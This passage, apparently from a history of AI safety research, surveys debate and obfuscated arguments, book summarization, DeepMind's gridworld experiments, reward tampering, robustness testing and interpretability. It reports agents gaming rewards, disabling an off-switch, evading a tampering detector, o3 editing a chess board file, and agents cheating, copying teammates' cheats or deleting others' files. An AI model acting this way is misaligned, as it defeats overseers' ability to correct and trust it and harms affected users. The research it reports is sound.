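Even under the improved rules, dishonest debaters could often use the obfuscated arguments described earlier, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate. Besides the example about prime factors, Barnes and Christiano gave a general method for constructing such arguments in formal logic.

Suppose Bob has to defend a false claim, $F$. He picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. He then asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. Alice knows that one of the assertions is false, but she would have to settle $A$ to say which.

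Bob can defend each assertion in the same way. To support $A$, he picks another uncertain statement, $B$, and asserts "if $B$, then $A$" and "if $B$ implies $A$, then $A$". Doing the same for the other assertion gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9 percent chance of finding it sound.

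A judge who learned to distrust arguments like this might also reject honest ones, which can look similar. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics answers, each argument had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it. Experts often know an answer from experience and may have no short proof that a layperson could follow.

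Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence comes from a small group working on one kind of problem. It still led them to change their plans and look for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion by debate. They thought theory and machine-learning experiments suited that problem better than experiments with people.

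*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. Alice, now called the prover, breaks her argument into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to judge how likely each part is to be true. An honest Bob can then win on average against a dishonest Alice, using about as much computation as she does, even if he never finds the flaw. But an honest Alice has to give a stable argument, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. If she claims that a piece of software works, she can support it with many overlapping tests, none of them decisive, but not with a chain of 1,024 claims that must all be true. Some true conclusions have no stable argument that Alice could find efficiently, and the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones.

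### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI applied the idea of splitting a task into parts to a real task, summarizing books. The books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words. Having people read each book before judging a summary would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

The team's software cut each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The software joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarized the result, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, labellers wrote example summaries or compared two of the model's, as in the earlier work on Reddit posts. They checked a summary only against the text the model had been given, which was itself made up of summaries at every level above the lowest.

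The team tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 percent scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores, but they were much better on average. The model's summaries tended to read like lists of events.

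Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because they accumulated mistakes from every level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level has no reason to object, because they see the summary and not the novel. Wu and colleagues pointed out that anyone with access to all the summaries could trace such a claim back to the original text, but they would need to suspect a mistake first.

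Other failures came from splitting up the book. A detail that matters only when the murderer is revealed looks unimportant in chapter two. Resentment may build through moments too small to appear in any chapter's summary, even if it is the book's main theme. This was a mild form of Yudkowsky's objection to amplification, that every part can be adequate while the whole fails to capture what matters. More training at the upper levels didn't help. A model trained only on the first group of sections and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on whole books, and the last large model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than its predecessor.

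The project also tested whether comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them, which the Reddit experiments had left open. The same labellers did both tasks on short sections of books. Up to about 10,000 examples, comparisons and written summaries worked about equally well. Beyond that, comparisons improved the model far more. Each comparison also took a third as long as writing a summary.

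### Debate with language models

Once language models could argue fluently, other researchers began testing debate. In 2022, short debates between people failed to help judges answer questions about short stories, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a clear benefit with questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 team attributed this to holding longer debates, letting judges ask questions, and not letting them read the story at all. Unlike in OpenAI's physics debates, the debaters could also quote from a source text, which gave judges something concrete to check.

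Experiments with language models in 2024 fitted this pattern. Debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Without hidden information, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It usually beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser in these comparisons had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and that when the advisers were human, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

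*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, it was about 50 percent.

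This is better evidence for debate among ordinary people than OpenAI had, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, and guessing alone would have raised accuracy from 41 percent to 50. The final figure is also far below the 90 percent that Barnes and her colleagues wanted. Combining several people's votes in a weighted average brought accuracy to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also reported that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, could easily have been due to chance.

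Debate had mixed effects when the judges were models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so there were fewer errors for a debate to correct and many correct answers it could overturn.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested how easily style can mislead people. The researchers had language models argue about who was guilty in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies, or keep returning to a favourable first impression. Among 369 participants, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's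 speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy, which is how debate is supposed to deal with such tricks. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if the opponent could reply.

### Training against a weaker judge

These experiments all tested finished debaters, but the original proposal was to use debate as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used debate to train a model on difficult competition mathematics. The model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, acted as the judge. It read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge saw the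 whole problem, so the debaters' only advantage over it was greater ability.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, a method whose accuracy peaks and then falls is of little use, because nobody would know when to stop training.

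The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favored longer critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training probably ends with the debaters exploiting the judge. In 2026, another team training debaters on easier mathematics saw its critic win with spurious objections, even as the solver's accuracy improved.

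### Where the results conflict

Honest debaters won nearly 90 percent of the time in the digit game, while liars often avoided being caught in OpenAI's physics debates. The difference probably lies in what the debaters could say. Debaters in the digit game pointed to pixels, which have only one meaning, and the search program that chose them played almost perfectly. The physics debaters used words, which can be ambiguous, and an honest physicist may not know which step of an argument is wrong. A game with exact rules can show that honesty is the best strategy under those rules. Human debates are better at uncovering tricks that the game's designers didn't think of, but their results depend on how well the participants lie, and few people have practised lying in debates as much as a model would in training.

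Experiments with models can provide that practice over many thousands of debates. But Kenton and his colleagues used a model as the judge, so they did not find out whether people would be harder or easier to fool. A solution to a competition problem is also short enough for a critic to check line by line, unlike the sprawling arguments that OpenAI's debaters could not handle. Still, their result weakens the claim that debate needs hidden information. They suggest that the main benefit appears only during training, as the solver finds the judge's weaknesses and the critic exposes them. A study of untrained debaters, also from 2026, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

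Other oversight methods have been tested less. Model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invent flaws. Rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning works well in mathematics, where each step can be checked. For AI agents doing open-ended work, however, it is too early to rank that method against debate and recursive reward modeling, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). The broadest comparison, a 2025 study summarized in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), tested weaker overseers against stronger systems in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For the same gap in ability, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success. In all four games, that chance fell as the stronger system improved.

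## DeepMind's experiments on specification, robustness and assurance

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 paper on interrupting agents and *AI Safety Gridworlds* came before DeepMind's three-part scheme for organizing its safety work. The scheme was therefore partly a way of sorting research already under way. The safety group put most of its experimental effort into specification, while other DeepMind researchers did much of the work on robustness.

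### Specification in the gridworlds

Each gridworld is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In most of them, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The agent learns from this reward, $R$, and the researchers also score it on the performance function, $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent.

In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. Pushing the box down gets the agent to the goal in five steps but leaves the box stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes two more steps, but the agent can still move the box back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a later study that reused the environment, lists scores on $R$ of 45 for the short route and 43 for the long one. The hidden function $R^*$ deducts 10 points for a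 box in a corner, which lowers the short route's score to 35 and leaves the long route's at 43.

Another environment is a tomato garden. The agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered to it, while $R^*$ is the number that are watered. If the agent stands on the cell that contains a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered to it.

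Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to collect plenty of reward but did badly on $R^*$. They ignored whether the box could be moved back, and they used the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm could observe $R^*$. They also asked how an agent could know that the bucket was a trick and not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler. The results revealed little about the two algorithms, but they gave researchers a target, which was to find a method that raised $R^*$ without using it in training and that also worked on other problems of the same kind.

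### A penalty for side effects

One such remedy would protect the box without anyone having to mention boxes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted $\beta \cdot d(s;s')$ from the agent's reward at each step, where

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\text{reach}(s',x)-\text{reach}(s,x),\,0\big)$$

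Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state to compare it with, and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, $\text{reach}(s,x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. The penalty is therefore the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Suppose a room has five places to stand and two vases, each of which is whole or broken, giving $5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$ states. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all 20 states, because it can break either or both. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only the 10 states in which that vase is broken, so $d = 10/20 = 0.5$. If it breaks both, it can reach only 5 states, so $d = 15/20 = 0.75$. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has already broken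 one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other.

A weakness of this penalty is that each additional broken vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and her co-authors suggested giving more weight to the states people care about, which might help.

They also found that the choice of baseline could make an agent behave strangely. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it, because eating can't be undone. The researchers then tried a baseline of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. It saved the vase and collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt. The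 vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalised for as long as it stayed intact. The researchers solved this by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in the sushi, vase and box environments, while the cruder measure still led the agent to push the box into the corner.

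The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld. It also relies on inaction being harmless. "Concrete Problems" had raised this difficulty with the example of a robot carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

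### Tampering with the reward

The bucket in the tomato garden lets the agent interfere with the information that determines its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes it from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the reward process.

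They analysed the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds what it tries to maximize, and circles everything else that matters. Solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. Without such a chain, making the agent more capable will not create the incentive. The method can't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

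Their main example is a gridworld with rocks and diamonds (the gems). The agent's reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{d}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{r}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designer wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both values of $\theta$. The agent can also step on switches that change each value between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that plays optimally sets both values to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, a chain runs from its action through $\theta$ to its reward.

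One way to break this chain is to have the agent judge its plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing from later having a function that gives more reward. However, if such an agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues' second version plans as if it would keep pursuing its present goal whatever happened to $\theta$. It has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

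This work was a mathematical analysis of ideal agents, and Everitt and his co-authors thought that existing agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. The first experiments with neural networks came a year later in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), which used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks in the same world, so it can tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks.

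Their method, decoupled approval, has the agent choose two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for pushing the blocks, but pushing them adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads. In ordinary training, pushing earns 10 and working earns 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that pushes the blocks half the time reads an average of $1 + 5 = 6$ when it asks about working and $0 + 5 = 5$ when it asks about pushing. Working stays ahead by 1 on average, however large the bonus is.

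| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent was probably accidental. Decoupled approval did equally well. Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that only seeks approval for its next action doesn't plan ahead to reach the blocks, though it will throw one that lies in its path.

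The proof assumes that tampering raises every score equally, and it would fail if the agent could raise only the score for tampering. The supervisor was also unrealistically good, because the researchers built it from a network trained on the true reward. A human supervisor would have to know which action was best in the long run, and the difficulty of knowing this also led OpenAI to debate and amplification.

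### A catalogue of accidents

DeepMind's researchers had deliberately built all these failures into their environments. Krakovna also kept a public list of cases in which specification gaming had surprised researchers. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a program playing Tetris paused the game indefinitely just before it would have lost.

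In 2019, the ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning*, which adopted DeepMind's three categories, linked to the list in its programme. The list then had over 40 entries, enough to show that the boat race was not an isolated case. But people tend to report accidents that are clear and amusing, so the list can't show how often agents game their objectives.

### Robustness

The algorithms also failed the robustness problems in the gridworlds. When Leike and colleagues moved the safe crossing over the lava by one cell, Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points, though a safe crossing would have earned about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava. In DeepMind's best-known robustness experiments of 2018, researchers who had not worked on *Gridworlds* looked for rare failures and mathematical guarantees instead of taking up this test.

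Ordinary testing needs many trials to find rare failures. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving, a company must drive at least that far to be reasonably sure its cars are safe enough. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed finding such failures with data from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often but in similar ways. They trained a network on those failures to predict the risk of failure from each starting condition. They then generated many starting conditions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

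DeepMind tested the method on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, so a tester could run tens of thousands of episodes and wrongly conclude that it never fell. The new method found a fall after 33 episodes. For the car, it found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Across five agents, the median improvement over random testing was 3,100 times for the humanoid and 198 times for the car.

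A search like this exaggerates the risk because it focuses on dangerous conditions. To estimate the true failure rate, the researchers gave each failure less weight the more they had favoured its starting condition. If they tested a condition 100 times as often as it would normally arise, each failure there counted as one hundredth. The estimate stays correct on average even when the risk predictor is poor, as long as every condition has some chance of being selected. The search itself depends more heavily on new failures resembling old ones. If training removes the familiar weaknesses and introduces a different kind, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places.

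Even a good search for failures can't prove that none remain. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), by Sven Gowal and colleagues, aimed for such proofs in image recognition. It considered an attacker who changes each pixel by up to a small amount, $\epsilon$, to make a network misclassify the image. Testing every possible change is infeasible, so the method calculates a range for each number inside the network.

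Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.2. After an attack, the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. If a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, its output lies between $2(0.4) - 3(0.3) = -0.1$ and $2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9$. The next layer's ranges are computed from these, and this repeats through the last layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within $\epsilon$ can change the answer.

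The ranges are usually too wide to prove anything, because the calculation combines worst cases that can't all happen at once. Gowal and colleagues therefore included the ranges in training, so that the network learned weights that kept them narrow. This simple method gave stronger guarantees than more elaborate methods, though the guarantees were much better for handwritten digits than for photographs. They also cover only small changes to pixels, so they wouldn't protect a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian in an unexpected place.

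Pushmeet Kohli, who made the comparison with keeping a bridge standing in his 80,000 Hours interview, co-authored the 2018 paper on searching for rare failures. His comparison is convincing for robustness, since a humanoid that falls over has failed by its developer's own measure. It is less convincing for specification, because the boat that circled in the lagoon scored so well that an engineer who looked only at the score would have seen nothing to fix.

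### Assurance

The clearest early result on control came from Orseau and Armstrong, who asked how to build an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. *Gridworlds* turned this question into a test. The agent's path to its goal runs through a corridor with a cell that freezes it half the time, but it can take a detour to press a button that disables the freezing.

An agent that ignores the button earns 42 points if it isn't interrupted. Half the time it is interrupted, and it then freezes and loses a point per step until the episode ends after 100 steps, so its average reward is $(42 - 100)/2 = -29$. Pressing the button disables the off switch and always earns 38, so an agent that maximizes reward will press it. The hidden performance function counts only the episodes without an interruption, so leaving the button alone scores higher, by 42 to 38.

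A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory had predicted. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which estimates how good each action would be if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. Operators who override some of the agent's actions change what it experiences but not which actions are best. Algorithms such as A2C estimate the value of what they actually do, interruptions included, so they learn to avoid being interrupted. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to make sure that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption imposed on it, not from the one it had chosen.

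The same property made Rainbow unsafe in another gridworld, where drinking a flask of whisky makes the agent move randomly. Rainbow drank it because it valued the route to the goal as if it would still walk straight afterwards. A version of Rainbow that learned from its actual behaviour avoided the whisky. The researchers had no algorithm that they could expect, on principled grounds, to be safe in both environments.

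Fixing a specification problem could also make an agent harder to control. In a different off-switch test, Krakovna and colleagues found that some of their side-effect penalties led the agent to disable the switch. These penalties compared the present with a world in which the agent had done nothing, and counted only lost options. Penalizing gained options as well kept the agent from disabling the switch, but also discouraged useful changes.

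DeepMind did less experimental work on monitoring. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues there trained a network to predict what simulated agents would do after watching their past behaviour. The tampering detector in the 2020 apple experiments was a more direct test of monitoring, and its results were discouraging. It caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But when the researchers used it to penalize a new agent during training, that agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

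Judging by these publications, assurance received the least work of the three parts. Its best result predated the scheme, and *Gridworlds* classed the subject of that result, interruption, as a specification problem. The detector was only a comparison method in a paper on another topic. Publications may understate the effort, though, because by the end of 2019 one of the safety group's three subteams worked on agent analysis. *Gridworlds* gives a practical reason for the gap: interpretability and formal verification had yet to be developed for deep reinforcement learning.

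### The turn to language models

*Alignment of Language Agents*, which Kenton, Everitt, Irving and others published in March 2021, applied the idea of specification to systems that act only by producing text. Such a system can go wrong because of the data it learns from, the way developers train it, or distributional shift. Kenton and his co-authors discussed deception, manipulation, harmful content and gaming of the objective. For example, a system trained to win people's approval might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

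The paper contained no experiments. It used the vocabulary of the earlier work but not its methods, because nobody could compute which states a conversation had made unreachable, and a gridworld could not represent a misleading sentence.

### Small worlds and large models

Leike and colleagues accepted that gridworlds leave out every problem that comes from complexity, but argued that an agent that behaves unsafely even there is unlikely to be safe in a harder setting. Krakovna and colleagues added that simple environments show one kind of bad behaviour clearly, where a complicated one would obscure it. It is still reasonable to doubt that experiments on a ten-by-ten grid reveal much about large language models. An agent that starts with random weights can't know that people care about the tomatoes rather than how they look, but a model trained on billions of pages of human writing might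 know this without being told.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow, as the simple agents had. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reasons at length before acting completed laps as intended. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between $R$ and $R^*$ grew.

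The study also shows that gridworld results are easy to misread. The researchers did not tell the models what the task was, so a model that failed to complete laps in the race was not necessarily cheating. Telling another version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 of the version that reasoned at length. The reasoning version also scored very well on the off-switch test, but only because it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect. In the environment where a supervisor is sometimes away, the models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini's visible score was about 15 points above its hidden one because the visible score left out the 30-point penalty in the half of episodes without a supervisor. The models were disregarding the rule altogether, whereas the environment was designed to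 detect models that obey it only when supervised.

Recent models have done much the same things in more realistic settings as the agents did in the grids. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. Everitt and colleagues had thought the agents of 2019 were mostly incapable of this kind of reward tampering.

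The broadest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which is the same mistake that the box in the corner modeled on a small scale.

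These results support using the gridworlds to predict which kinds of failure to expect, but not how often they will happen, since rates differ almost eightyfold between models that all read the same sort of instructions. Developers have evidently found ways to reduce cheating in such tests, though Gray Swan's figures don't show which methods worked. Asking a model to behave helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises. Increasingly strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system itself. The apple-collecting agent had adapted to its detector in a similar way, though through training.

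Some failures occur only when several agents interact, a setting that the 2017 suite left out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which language-model agents could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's cheating to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Testing agents one at a time would miss most of that increase.

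All of these are still tests, and evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. People notice a missing file more readily than a faked test result, so the true proportions may be quite different. But if the order is right, users more often encounter destructive actions, the problem for which DeepMind's best remedy was never applied outside gridworlds.

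## The study of trained networks by OpenAI's Clarity team

OpenAI's Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, studied the inside of trained networks, whereas DeepMind's experiments judged agents by their behavior. DeepMind's scheme would class the Clarity team's work as assurance. In 2018 Olah began trying to explain individual units of a network by the weights that connect them. Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert and Michael Petrov extended the work or built tools for it. They published in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped found because machine learning conferences mostly rewarded record scores on benchmarks.

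The Clarity team tried to understand how trained networks compute their answers. This was a separate line of safety work from oversight methods such as debate and amplification, which aim to improve the training signal. Even a perfect signal doesn't determine how a network computes its answers, so two networks that agree on every training example may disagree on a new one.

### Olah's reasons

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) recorded four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, and Olah agreed that the account was broadly accurate. He put auditing first. Developers would examine what a system had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the system and train another. Hubinger called this second chance a mulligan. The approach works only if the system isn't actively deceiving the interpretability tools.

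The team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said he didn't think ordinary testing was enough, because developers can test only for problems they have thought of, and he was most worried about the ones they hadn't. A system might also do the right thing for the wrong reason, for instance by helping people only because doing so happens to earn reward.

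Olah also hoped that engineers who understood their models would design them deliberately, and therefore notice weaknesses earlier. He compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who had seen only such bridges might not know what to worry about in a bigger one.

A third use would have combined the team's work with human feedback, so that people could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. Such feedback might have caught the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that this training might produce a model that merely looked good when examined with the tool. DeepMind's apple-collecting agent later evaded its tampering detector in much the same way.

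The most speculative use was "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, without deploying the model as an agent. With Google Translate, this would mean studying what the program had learned about languages instead of using it to translate. Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with agents, and he placed most of his hopes in the other uses.

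He accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI development too. He reasoned that this would happen only if design based on understanding worked better than automated trial and error, in which case safety would also gain. He was betting that the gain to safety would be larger.

### How to read a network

The team worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with around 10,000 units, or neurons. A neuron adds up the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

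$$a = \max(0,\; w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + b)$$

Here $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the earlier neurons' outputs, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant. A neuron "fires" when $a$ is above zero.

Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. Nobody can follow the instructions without knowing what the variables stand for. The weights in the first layer are easy to understand because they apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. In later layers, the researchers first had to work out what the neurons represented.

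One technique, feature visualization, starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. Everything in the resulting image is there because it increased the neuron's firing, so the image is evidence of cause and not just correlation. However, it shows only what makes the neuron fire most strongly, and the neuron may respond weakly to something quite different. The team therefore also looked at dataset examples, which are real photographs that make the neuron fire strongly, moderately or hardly at all. But many of the photographs that make one curve detector fire most strongly show clocks, so a researcher who had only the photographs might wrongly conclude that it detects clocks.

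Once the researchers knew what the neurons in two adjacent layers responded to, they could interpret the weights connecting them. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of its field of view with wheels in the lower part. Suppose, for illustration, that windows contribute 2, wheels contribute 2 and the bias $b$ is −3. Either one alone gives $2 - 3 = -1$, and the neuron does not fire. Windows above wheels give $4 - 3 = 1$, and it fires.

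The network recognises dogs' heads with a more elaborate arrangement across four layers. One chain of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image chain to heads facing right, and each chain suppresses the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. This surprised the researchers, because training could easily have produced something cruder, such as a neuron that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

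Researchers can also test such an interpretation by deleting the neuron. If the neuron detects right-facing heads and necks, deleting it should harm the recognition of animals facing right but not of other animals. Olah reported in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) that deleting it did cause the network to misclassify animals facing right.

### The claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims in March 2020 that would, if true, justify studying networks at this scale:

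- Features are the basic units of a network, and people can understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, $v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots$. Often a single neuron is enough.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

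Olah and his co-authors called the claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

The evidence for features was the best. It included some features that nobody had predicted, so the researchers were not finding only what they expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

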